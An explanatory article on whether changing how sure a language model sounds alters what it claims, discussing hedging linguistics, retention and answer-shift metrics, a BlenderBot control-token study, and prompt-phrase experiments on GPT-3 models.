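# Does making a language model sound less sure change what it claims?

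## What counts as a change of tone and what counts as a change of claim

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, based on all the text before it. These models often give wrong answers in the same tone as right ones, so researchers have looked for ways to make them sound less sure where they should. One method, used in a 2020 chatbot, is to put a special symbol called a control token in front of the text. Researchers can also give the model a plain instruction, train it further, or use a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations while it writes to shift its behaviour.

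Suppose a model normally answers "Woody Allen" when asked who directed the film *Anything Else*. After one of these treatments, it might reply "I'm not certain, but I think it was Woody Allen", "I'm not certain, but I think it was Noah Baumbach", or just "I'm not certain who directed it". The three replies sound about equally doubtful, but only the first gives the reader the same information as before, with a warning that it may be wrong.

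The claim of an answer, also called its content, is what the answer asserts about the world without its hedges. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". Expressed confidence is how sure the model sounds or says it is, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its own statement, commonly the agreement between repeated samples. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence in an assertion as one minus the share of sampled replies that contradict it. If 12 of 20 replies name Woody Allen and eight name someone else, internal confidence in the answer "Woody Allen" is 0.6.

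People often confuse calibration with faithfulness. Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the answers are correct. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition that, among answers with stated confidence p, a share p should be correct. Faithfulness is the match between expressed confidence and the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. For a reply with one assertion, Eikema and colleagues score faithfulness as one minus the gap between the two, so a reply that sounds 90% sure of a name when the model's internal confidence is 0.6 scores 0.7. A model that learned a false claim in training and repeats it in every sample is perfectly faithful when it writes "certainly", but it has also made a confident error, meaning a wrong answer without a hedge (some papers say "confident hallucination").

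Putting a number on how sure a sentence sounds takes some judgement. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that a hedged answer conveyed to them. In English, the gap between the two averaged about 23 percentage points. Many readers may therefore see no difference in confidence between "probably" and "likely".

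### Hedges that leave the claim alone and hedges that alter it

The linguistic study of hedges goes back to Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, who used the term for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in how these words affect truth rather than how they express doubt. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird. So "sort of" changes what must be the case for the sentence to be true, as does "approximately" in Lakoff's example that approximately half of the prime numbers have the form 4N + 1. Lakoff also reports the linguist Robin Lakoff's observation about sentences like "I think that Harry is coming", where the speaker makes the same claim about Harry as in "Harry is coming" but asserts it less firmly.

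Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, divided hedges into two kinds, using conversations among physicians in a pediatric intensive-care unit. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the field, gives their examples. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes the statement's truth conditions. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which shows how committed the speaker is to the statement without changing its truth conditions. Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Hedged testimony* treats "I think" at the end of a sentence as weakening how forcefully the speaker backs the content, without changing the content.

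In research on language models, "hedge" usually means a shield, such as "I think", and the definition above follows that use. Adding "I think" to "it was forty" doesn't change the claim, but changing "forty" to "about forty" makes it looser. If the true figure is 42, "about forty" is right and "forty" is wrong.

The linguist Skelton objected, in a passage that Viadrina quotes, that the split is "sustainable only in the abstract". The objection has some merit, since people say "around 1990" because they are unsure of the year, and then an approximator acts as a shield. But this is a limited problem for measuring claims, because one can ask which facts would make a sentence false without knowing why the speaker chose the wording. Strong doubt is a harder case. One of the models that Eikema and colleagues trained produced the sentence "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two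 of Us." Without the hedge, the claim is that Elsley directed the film. An ordinary reader would take the full sentence as closer to a denial, but a test that searches replies for names would still record Elsley as the answer.

### Four ways a claim can change

| What happens to the claim | A reply about *Anything Else* | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | "Possibly Noah Baumbach" | Answer retention and answer shift |
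| Withdrawn | "I don't know who directed it" | Abstention, together with the error rate among the answers that remain |
| Made less specific | "Probably an American director" | How many possibilities the claim still rules out |
| Given added material | "Woody Allen, perhaps with a co-director" | The number of new assertions, and how many are true |

Accuracy alone is a poor way to detect whether a model has replaced its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After a change of tone, ten of the right answers become wrong and ten of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 50%, but answer retention, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

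A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this in models that engineers had compressed to save memory. Across seven standard tests, accuracy moved by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips. The two kinds of flip nearly balanced, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers. Their explanation for the balance is that when a model is wrong, its preferred option tends to have only a small lead over the runner-up, so a small disturbance overturns it. In one compressed 70-billion-parameter model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, against 5.0% of the right ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise separates fidelity to the original model from accuracy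 on tasks. Compression has nothing to do with hedging, but the same arithmetic applies to any disturbance, including an attempt to change a model's tone.

Retention has a blind spot of its own. If a model swaps one wrong name for another, retention does not register it, and Dutta and colleagues left such swaps out of their flip count too. Answer shift covers this case. It is how far the distribution of distinct answers moves, ignoring wording and hedges. To measure it, Eikema and colleagues draw 20 replies to each question under each condition, group replies that mean the same thing, and compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions:

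TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the 20 original replies split 12/6/2 between three names, and the 20 replies after the change split 9/6/5. The proportions go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0 and 0.15, and half their sum is 0.15, which means three replies in 20 have moved to a different name. The most frequent name stays the same, so comparing only the top answers would show no change.

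A distance of 0.15 on one question is no more than we would expect from chance. Two independent sets of 20 replies from an unchanged model with those starting proportions would differ by about 0.16 on average. Eikema and colleagues account for this by comparing the original model with itself on two separate sets of samples and using that distance as a baseline for all the others. An answer-shift figure without such a baseline is hard to interpret.

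A model can withdraw a claim by abstaining, which means declining to give an answer. Measuring this takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) shows why both are needed. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about "this chief". Coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%, mostly because the models asked what the user meant. Selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, yet the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models answered fewer questions.

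In the same study, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the replies that both scored for correctness, but a later audit found that they had marked many pure requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues recoded 247 replies as abstentions. "I'm not sure which team you mean" expresses doubt but makes no claim, and counting such replies as errors makes it look as though doubtful wording lowers a model's accuracy.

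Specificity is how many possibilities a claim rules out. Among the hundred years of a century, "1935" rules out 99 and "the 1930s" rules out 90, so the year is more specific than the decade. When the possibilities can't be counted, one claim is still more specific than another if it implies the other but the other doesn't imply it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), which rewrites claims to be vaguer instead of hedging them, uses this relation. The vaguer claim is true in every possible world where the more specific one is, so it is at least as probable. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (2022) uses pairs of answers, such as "London" and "England" for a birthplace, and counts how often a model gives the more specific answer the higher probability. Whether a vaguer answer lowers retention depends on the grader. A lenient grader marks "England" correct and records no loss, while a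 strict one marks it as an error even though it is true.

Added material is the easiest of the four to miss. When Eikema and colleagues prompted an unmodified 13-billion-parameter model to express uncertainty about *Anything Else*, it named Woody Allen as the director but said he might have shared the credit with others, which the question hadn't asked about. Their accuracy test checks only whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply, since hedges make exact matching difficult, so this reply passes. A reply that listed five directors, including Allen, would also pass. Catching these additions requires splitting replies into separate assertions, finding those with no counterpart in the original answer, and checking each one.

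### Why a change of tone might move the claim

There is a simple reason to expect a link, and it comes from the order of the words. A model writes from left to right. If the hedge comes before the answer, the probability of producing both is

p(hedge, answer | question) = p(hedge | question) × p(answer | question, hedge)

The last factor is the important one because the model computes the name from text that already includes "I'm not sure, but". Models learn from human writing, and people who begin that way are presumably wrong more often than people who state a thing flatly. A model that reproduces this pattern will spread its probability over more names after a hedge.

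As an invented example, suppose a model opens 20% of its replies to a certain question with a hedge, and those replies are right 30% of the time, while its other replies are right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. If someone puts the hedge at the start of every reply and the model writes the rest, accuracy drops to 30%, although the model itself has not changed. The hedge has the same effect whether a person or the model wrote it, because the model computes the next word from the text so far, and the text is the same in both cases.

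With the hedge last, the order of the factors reverses:

p(answer, hedge | question) = p(answer | question) × p(hedge | question, answer)

When the hedge comes after the name, the model produces the name from the question alone, and the hedge can respond to the name but not change it. Finlay and colleagues describe confidence before the answer as an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, and confidence after it as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated in nearly all settings, though the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a linear readout of the model's activations just before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in confidence, and a readout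 just after it explained about 75%. The stated confidence seems to come from a separate evaluation of the finished answer.

A model's evaluation of an answer can be poor. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) held the answer fixed and asked models to rate their confidence in it. The correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and rewording a correct answer changed its rating. So a hedge added after the answer doesn't change the claim, but it may not indicate whether the claim is correct.

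Putting the hedge last also protects the answer less than it seems to. In a reply of several sentences, a hedge at the end of one sentence still comes before the next. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so any doubt in the working comes before the answer even if the final sentence ends with its hedge. An instruction to sound unsure comes before the whole reply, so it can alter both factors whatever their order. The model may pick another name, or none, because it was told to be cautious. A steering vector goes further, since it changes the computation that produces the probabilities at every word for which it is active, including the name. Training can do the same permanently by changing the model's parameters.

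### Why correlation is not enough

Sadi and colleagues have the data to check whether hedged replies are worse than unhedged ones, but their categories don't separate the two cleanly. Their prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention uncertainty, so any hedges were the models' own. Raters coded a reply as hedged if it contained something like "I think" or "might". Plain statements shared a middle category with weak hedges such as "likely", so some of the "unhedged" replies expressed mild doubt.

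The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging is a weak warning signal, with an AUROC of 0.56 in the study. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only about 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers were hedged, so discarding them all would lower the error rate from about 44% to 40%.

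These data cannot show that hedging lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 40.2%. The questions varied enormously in difficulty, and by the study's estimate, a question one standard deviation harder than average had roughly 16 times the odds of a wrong answer. Hard questions may produce both hedges and errors, with neither causing the other. Hedges and errors are still associated after allowing for differences between questions and models (an odds ratio of 2.45), so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. But the association doesn't show whether an early hedge led to a wrong answer or a shaky answer led to a hedge. The models ran on a setting that gives one fixed reply per question, so nobody can compare hedged and unhedged replies to the same question.

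Researchers can test whether tone affects claims by asking a model each question twice, once as usual and once with its expressed confidence pushed up or down, and comparing the claims. Because the question is the same both times, its difficulty can't explain a difference. A second run without the intervention shows how much the answers vary by chance. However, few interventions change tone alone. An instruction to be cautious may make the model decline to answer as well as hedge, and a strong enough steering vector will disrupt the model whichever way it points. A fair control is an intervention of the same kind and size that is unrelated to certainty, such as an instruction about formality or a random vector of equal length. If the control changes the answers just as much, researchers can't attribute the original effect to the change in expressed confidence.

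## A chatbot with control tokens for certainty

*Linguistic calibration through metacognition* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to change how sure a chatbot sounded while keeping its answer. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research, worked with BlenderBot, Facebook's family of chatbots. A journal published the study in 2022 with additional results, and the figures below draw on both versions.

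*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes BlenderBot, a chatbot meant for small talk. Its developers trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on conversations written by crowdworkers. They judged it mainly by asking people which of two chatbots they would rather talk to and which sounded more human. Mielke and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, with no documents to consult.

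Human raters marked only 4.8% of the chatbot's replies as correct. An automatic classifier counted 29.45% of the replies as confident (the raters' figure was about 28%), and only about 14% of the confident replies were correct.

The raters sorted replies by tone into four categories: admitting not knowing, expressing uncertainty, answering confidently and ignoring the question. All three raters chose the same category for only 43.6% of replies, partly because BlenderBot's settings required each reply to have at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reply could not end at "I don't know" and often continued with a confident claim. Mielke and colleagues therefore merged the first two categories in much of their analysis.

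### Choosing the tone

The system they built first estimates whether BlenderBot's reply is correct, then rewrites the reply in a tone that matches the estimate. The estimate comes from a calibrator, a small network that takes BlenderBot's internal activations for the question and reply and outputs the probability that the reply is correct. They trained it on 50,000 questions, counting a reply as correct if an automatic check found any accepted answer in it.

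On average, the calibrator's probabilities were within about 0.02 of the observed share of correct replies, but giving every reply a 5% chance of being correct would also come close. A stricter score, the average negative log-likelihood, penalises a forecast more when it gave less probability to the actual outcome. The calibrator scored 0.165, where lower is better, and a constant forecast of 4.8% would score about 0.19. A separate language model that read only the text, with no access to BlenderBot's activations, scored 0.1635. So the calibrator may mostly have learned which questions BlenderBot tends to get wrong.

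In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva later distinguished their aim, faithfulness, from Mielke and colleagues' aim, calibration.

The control tokens follow a method from *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020). Smith and colleagues labelled each conversation with one of 217 styles, put the label after the conversation so far, and trained a chatbot to write the next reply. The chatbot learned which style went with each label, so a user could choose the style by choosing the label. Mielke and colleagues used only three labels, for "don't know", low certainty and high certainty.

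To teach BlenderBot these labels, the researchers marked the tone of each of its replies to 25,000 TriviaQA questions. They threw out the wrong and off-topic replies and trained the model to reproduce the rest from the question and the label. If the rates in the test set held here, only about 1,200 replies would pass this filter, most of them confident and very few admitting ignorance. They repeated examples to restore the usual mix of tones.

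The resulting model, called the tone-only model here, receives the question and the desired tone but not BlenderBot's original reply. It therefore has to generate a new answer, with the certainty token already in the text. Mielke and colleagues found that changing the token often changed the answer too.

### Feeding the original answer back in

To fix this, they trained a second model, called the rewriter here, that also takes BlenderBot's original reply as input. Its other inputs are the question, a certainty token and a content token, which is either SAME or DIFF. They trained it to output what the tone-only model wrote for the same question and certainty token.

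Choosing the content token requires knowing whether two replies make the same claim. Mielke and colleagues used correctness as a shortcut, because two correct replies to a trivia question should give the same answer, while a correct reply and a wrong one should give different answers.

| Original reply | Tone-only model's reply | Content token in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | SAME |
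| Correct | Wrong | DIFF |
| Wrong | Correct | DIFF |
| Wrong | Wrong | None; they discarded the pair |

The DIFF examples give the model a contrast to learn from. In use, the content token is always SAME, which is meant to keep the claim the same while the certainty token controls how sure the reply sounds.

The tokens controlled the rewriter's tone very well. Raters judged 96.27% of its replies confident under the high-certainty token, and about 99% not confident under either of the other two. Under the high-certainty token, the rewriter also kept 88.46% of the answers that BlenderBot had originally got right, compared with 56.81% for the tone-only model.

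The change of tone can't explain all of the tone-only model's losses. In the final test of 3,793 questions, BlenderBot gave about 183 correct replies, about 146 of them already confident. So the high-certainty token required no change of tone for about four in five of the correct answers. Even if the tone-only model lost every correct answer that BlenderBot had hedged, it must also have lost more than a quarter of the confident ones. Retraining presumably disturbed some answers by itself, much as compression did in Dutta and colleagues' work, but the study had no control with unrelated tokens to show how many.

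This also makes the 88.46% figure weaker evidence about hedging than it looks, since it mostly measures whether the chatbot keeps its confident answers when asked for confidence. Mielke and colleagues give no retention figure for the low-certainty token, which the finished chatbot used for nearly every question.

They also report that the finished chatbot repeated 61.65% of BlenderBot's 146 confident, correct answers word for word. This seems inconsistent with their other results. Only 60 of BlenderBot's 1,062 confident replies were still confident in the finished chatbot, and adding a hedge changes a reply's wording. Even if all 60 were correct, they would be only about 41% of the 146. The figure probably describes the rewriter when it is given the high-certainty token for every question. If so, the rewriter often copies a reply whose tone already fits.

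### Why forcing certainty raised accuracy

With the high-certainty token on every question, overall accuracy rose from 4.8% to 7.7%, a statistically significant gain. If the rewriter kept 88.46% of the originally correct answers, those account for about 4.2 percentage points, and the other 3.5 must come from questions that BlenderBot had originally answered incorrectly. The rewriter therefore lost about 20 correct answers and gained about 130, all with the content token set to SAME.

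The study was not designed to find out why, so what follows is conjecture. The explanation that seems most likely to me would be the simplest one: 

a confident reply has to name something. Raters found that 97% of BlenderBot's "don't know" replies and 89% of its uncertain ones were absurd, unrelated or without any answer, against 34% of its confident ones. Asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot expressed doubt and then talked about which novel the film was based on. A reply like that can't be correct, so pushing the model to name an answer can only help.

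Another result in the study fits this explanation. Mielke and colleagues removed the minimum length and a rule against repeating phrases from the same BlenderBot, without retraining it or using a certainty token. The share of confident replies rose from 29.45% to 75.48%, and accuracy on the automatic check rose from 4.96% to 6.43%. Much of BlenderBot's doubtful language may have been padding to reach the 20-token minimum.

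The training data may also have contributed to the rise in accuracy. SAME appeared in training only when the target reply was correct, so the rewriter could have learned the token partly as a signal to give a correct answer. But the same rewriter also received SAME when it ran with low certainty, and accuracy did not rise significantly there. Word order could explain the difference, since BlenderBot's own replies that opened with "I'm not sure, but" usually went on to give a wrong answer or none.

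### Results of the finished chatbot

In the finished chatbot, the calibrator chooses the certainty token. Mielke and colleagues used 1,000 test questions to find the cut-offs that made confident replies correct most often, and left those questions out of the final test. With these cut-offs, replies with an estimated chance of being correct above 0.375 got the high-certainty token and all others got the low-certainty token. The chatbot never used the "don't know" token.

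| Setting | Confident replies | Correct among confident replies | Confident errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 28% | 13.7% | about 240 |
| High certainty on every question | 96.5% | 7.9% | about 890 |
| Low certainty on every question | 0.7% | 22.2% | about 5 |
| Calibrator chooses | 1.9% | 38.9% | about 12 |

The share of confident replies that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9% (28 of 72), while overall accuracy did not change significantly (4.8% to 5.1%). With only 72 confident replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 50%, but the improvement over the original is far too large to be chance.

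Most of the drop in confident errors came from hedging almost everything, which doesn't require a calibrator. Using low certainty on every question left even fewer confident errors. The calibrator added a small group of confident replies that were right more often, with 28 correct ones compared with about six when every question got low certainty. But correct answers lost their confident tone too. BlenderBot had stated about 146 correct answers confidently, while the finished chatbot hedged roughly 165 of its 193 correct answers.

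### Whether the claims stayed the same

Mielke and colleagues describe the SAME setting as changing the tone "without changing the answer to the question". That claim has some support for correct answers, at least under high certainty, but very little for wrong answers, which made up about 95% of BlenderBot's replies.

The gap comes from how they built the training data. They discarded pairs in which both replies were wrong "because there are so many different ways to be incorrect", and with models this weak, those were the great majority of pairs. In the remaining pairs, whenever the original reply was wrong, the content token was DIFF and the target was a correct answer. The rewriter was therefore never trained to repeat a wrong answer, but in use it mostly receives a wrong reply together with SAME.

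In two examples that the study presents as successes, the finished chatbot changed what was claimed as well as how certain it sounded. Asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, BlenderBot said it was a kind of amphisbaenia, a group of legless reptiles, that lives in fresh water. The finished chatbot replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so one wrong claim replaced another, and neither accuracy nor retention reflects that change. BlenderBot also said that a garron, which is a small horse, was a lizard native to the Americas. The finished chatbot still said it was a lizard, but with a hedge. It left out the Americas and added, without hedging, that Garron is a town in France.

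Mielke and colleagues chose those two examples by hand, but they also printed two chosen at random. In one, the rewriter kept BlenderBot's wrong answer, Michael Phelps, under all three certainty tokens. In the other, BlenderBot had answered the question about the von Trapp children without giving a number. Under the two doubtful tokens, the rewriter added that there were eight, though the film has seven. Under the high-certainty token, it also listed three of the children, including Johnny Depp.

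The raters' totals suggest that such changes were common. The raters separated wrong answers that addressed the question from replies that were absurd, unrelated or empty. With all tones combined, wrong but relevant answers made up about 20% of BlenderBot's replies and about 26% of the finished chatbot's, while overall accuracy barely changed. Many questions that had received no real answer now received a hedged wrong one.

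When the claim changes, the hedge can also be based on the wrong claim. The calibrator estimates the chance that BlenderBot's original reply is correct, so in the frogmouth case it rated the reply about a reptile, but the user saw the one about a fish. This hardly matters with BlenderBot, since both claims are usually wrong, but it would matter with a model whose answers are often right.

Researchers still use the approach of writing the answer first and adjusting the tone afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a language model a finished response and a list of hedging words, and tells it to rewrite the response without changing its meaning. Later training methods are also meant to preserve the answer, even when it is wrong.

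### How much a weak model can show

BlenderBot's accuracy is very low even for its size. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured 57.84% on TriviaQA for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about as many parameters as BlenderBot and also answered without documents. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 83.30% for the much larger Trinity Large Base, with five worked examples in its prompt. The tests differ, but not by enough to explain gaps this large.

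BlenderBot is right only 4.8% of the time, so its accuracy can't fall far. Under high certainty, the rewriter lost 11.5% of the correct answers, which lowers BlenderBot's accuracy by about half a percentage point. A few wrong answers that become right by chance can easily offset that. The same rate of loss would lower the Llama model's accuracy by almost seven points, before counting any gains. So the finding that calibration did not reduce accuracy is weak evidence that the method would be safe for a better model.

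On the other hand, a better model might lose a smaller share, since many of BlenderBot's answers were probably guesses that a small disturbance could change. Hedging nearly every answer also makes sense for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, but a model that is right 80% of the time has to identify the 20% of its answers that need hedging.

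## Phrases of certainty and doubt written into the prompt

Mielke and colleagues had to retrain BlenderBot to control its tone. With larger language models, a researcher can instead write the first words of the answer, such as "I think it's", and let the model finish the sentence. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, did this with 50 phrases and six OpenAI models. Every question received every phrase, so hedges could not be more common on hard questions than on easy ones, as they may have been in Sadi and colleagues' data.

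Of the 50 phrases, 31 express doubt ("Maybe it's"), 18 express certainty ("I'm certain it's"), and plain "It's" expresses neither. Zhou and colleagues also marked which phrases contain a factive verb, one that presupposes the truth of what follows. For example, "realize" in "We realize it's Paris" is factive, but "believe" in "We believe it's Paris" is not. They coded 11 of the 18 certainty phrases as factive, including "It must be", which has no factive verb in the usual sense. They also labeled evidentials, which indicate where the information came from, as in "I've heard it's" or "Wikipedia says it's".

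The classification of some of these phrases is debatable. For example, "Wikipedia says it's" counts as doubt, while "Wikipedia confirms it's" counts as certainty. Eight of the 31 doubt phrases cite Wikipedia or the internet, and many readers would find those fairly reassuring.

The researchers used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus a fourth set of 53 questions about capital cities. They kept only questions with one-word answers in the model's vocabulary, which favours well-known names. They counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared in its first ten tokens. Most of the analysis concerns Davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models.

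### What the phrases did to accuracy

The study's best-known figure is that accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the phrase. That spread comes from questions about capital cities, where Davinci got 14% right after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. The range was narrower elsewhere. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

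Across the four sets, Davinci averaged 47% after doubt phrases and 40% after certainty phrases, a gap of seven percentage points. The gap on capital cities was 17 points. If the four sets count equally, the gap on the other three averaged about four points.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to factive verbs. The fourth column below is a rough check of this, calculated from their published averages on the assumption that each phrase counts equally.

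| Model | All certainty phrases | Factive phrases | Certainty phrases that are not factive (calculated) | Doubt phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9.1% | 7.8% | about 11% | 7.9% |
| Babbage | 25.7% | 23.7% | about 29% | 27.2% |
| Curie | 31.3% | 29.3% | about 34% | 33.3% |
| Davinci | 39.2% | 34.7% | about 46% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 55.5% | about 64% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 77.1% | about 83% | 82.2% |

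Without the factive phrases, phrases of certainty yield about the same accuracy as phrases of doubt in every model. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that factive phrases lower accuracy than to the claim that certainty does. However, two of the seven remaining certainty phrases cite research or a textbook, which may raise the group's average. Purely emphatic phrases like "I'm certain it's" could still do somewhat worse than hedges.

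Davinci named all 53 capitals correctly with no added phrase, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why "We realize it's" lowered its accuracy so much. A plausible explanation is that people rarely write "We realize it's" before a name. They write "We realize it's a difficult question", and a reply that continues this way uses up its ten tokens without naming a city. The study reports only accuracy, so its results don't distinguish replies that named the wrong capital from replies that named none. The researchers checked whether rare phrases do worse in general and found almost no correlation between a phrase's improbability and the accuracy of the answers (−0.03). That doesn't rule out this explanation, because a common phrase can also lead away from an answer.

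Evidentials helped a little on average. Davinci scored 44.9% with them and 43.3% without, and GPT-4 scored 82.0% and 79.9%. On Natural Questions, the seven phrases that beat the plain prompt all name Wikipedia or the internet as a source. Davinci had no access to either, so these attributions were false, as the researchers warn.

### Hedges compared with no phrase

Hedges led to higher accuracy than certainty phrases on average, but on TriviaQA ordinary hedges still lowered accuracy compared with adding no phrase. Davinci scored 62.5% with the plain prompt and 55.5% with the best ordinary hedge. Only "Online says it's" did better than the plain prompt, at 66%.

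On *Jeopardy!* questions, little of that drop in accuracy may come from doubt. Davinci scored 45% with no phrase, 39% after "It must be", 38% after "It's" and 37% after "It could be". The score was only one percentage point lower after "It could be" than after the neutral "It's", a difference of two answers out of 200, so most of the drop seems to come from adding any phrase at all.

The doubt phrases did change the model's probabilities slightly. They spread probability more evenly over the options below the top one, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 2.98 on TriviaQA, compared with 2.92 after certainty phrases. When the top answer was correct, its probability was 53% after doubt phrases and 55% after certainty phrases. These differences are consistent with the idea that a hedge makes the model spread probability over more names, but they are tiny.

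Zhou and colleagues also tried phrases with numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the number was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 0% and 100%. The numbers did not match actual accuracy well. For example, after "I'm 90% sure it's", Davinci got 57% of the TriviaQA answers right.

A smaller experiment in the appendix is more relevant to what happens when a model hedges by itself. The researchers gave GPT-3 about 50 worked examples that added a phrase of doubt to answers the model was less sure of, or a phrase of certainty to answers it was more sure of. They then tested it on 100 TriviaQA questions.

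| Where the examples put the phrase | Accuracy with doubt phrases | Accuracy with certainty phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| After the answer | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| No phrases in the examples | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Accuracy did not change when the phrase came after the answer, but it fell by 11 to 19 points when the phrase came first, as one would expect if the model conditions its answer on the words before it. Accuracy was also lower here with phrases of doubt than with phrases of certainty, the reverse of the main result. The reversal is weak evidence because it rests on 100 questions and a handful of phrases, but it is another reason to doubt that hedging generally leads to higher accuracy than certainty.

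### Imitation of the training text

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people use these phrases. They searched posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Per million words, phrases of doubt appeared 436 times in answers and 222 times in questions, while phrases of certainty appeared 104 times in answers and 280 times in questions. If people who write "I'm sure" are usually asking for help, a model may have learned that useful information seldom follows such phrases.

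The pattern is fairly solid for phrases of doubt. "I think", "it could be", "it might be" and "it should be" are each about two or three times as common in answers as in questions. For phrases of certainty, the pattern depends on "I know", which accounts for 245 of their 280 occurrences in questions. People asking for help often write things like "I know how to do this in Python, but". Without "I know", certainty phrases are about equally common, at 34.4 per million words in questions and 34.7 in answers.

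The counted phrases also differ from the tested ones. The 50 include "It must be", which appears nearly twice as often in answers as in questions, but not "I know" or "I'm sure". The corpus count omits "We realize it's" and the other factive phrases with "we", although factive phrases account for most of the accuracy gap.

The argument also has a gap. In the experiment every phrase came after the label "A:", so the prompt already marked the text as an answer. The argument then depends on how often Stack Exchange answers that begin with each phrase are right, which the researchers did not measure. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on a different collection of text, although it probably contained similar forum posts.

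"100%" may have this effect because models learn from such text to associate it with doubt. In a sample of 100 uses from the same posts, 44 were negated, as in "never be 100% accurate", and only three expressed full certainty. But this is also only an association, and nobody retrained a model without those posts to see whether the effect went away.

Later work on imitation has had mixed results. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models with public training data for an answer and then for the probability that the answer was right. For each reply, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled only the request for a probability. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the stated probability, by comparing how training on each text would change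 the model.

In OLMo2-13B, generic confidence texts won more of these comparisons than texts about the subject; the ratio of subject wins to generic wins was 0.78. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, so texts about the subject won more. Only the 13B result is what imitation of confident language would produce. Both results concern a number stated after the answer, so they give little evidence of why an opening phrase would change the answer.

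### Using the phrases to detect errors

If adding a phrase to the prompt changes some of a model's answers but not others, the answers that change may be less trustworthy. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) used this idea to detect errors. They asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022, about 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining two facts, and 997 from NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions. Then they asked again with one of four phrases at the start of the answer. Annotators judged whether each new answer was correct and whether it agreed with the answer given without the phrase.

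Before any phrase, 34.5% of the HotpotQA answers and 54.4% of the NQ-open answers were factual, meaning correct.

| Phrase | HotpotQA: accuracy | Factual answers kept | Non-factual answers kept | NQ-open: accuracy | Factual answers kept | Non-factual answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It must be" | 36.7% | 82.8% | 32.9% | 58.1% | 88.9% | 40.9% |
| "Undoubtedly it is" | 35.8% | 90.4% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 90.1% | 46.2% |
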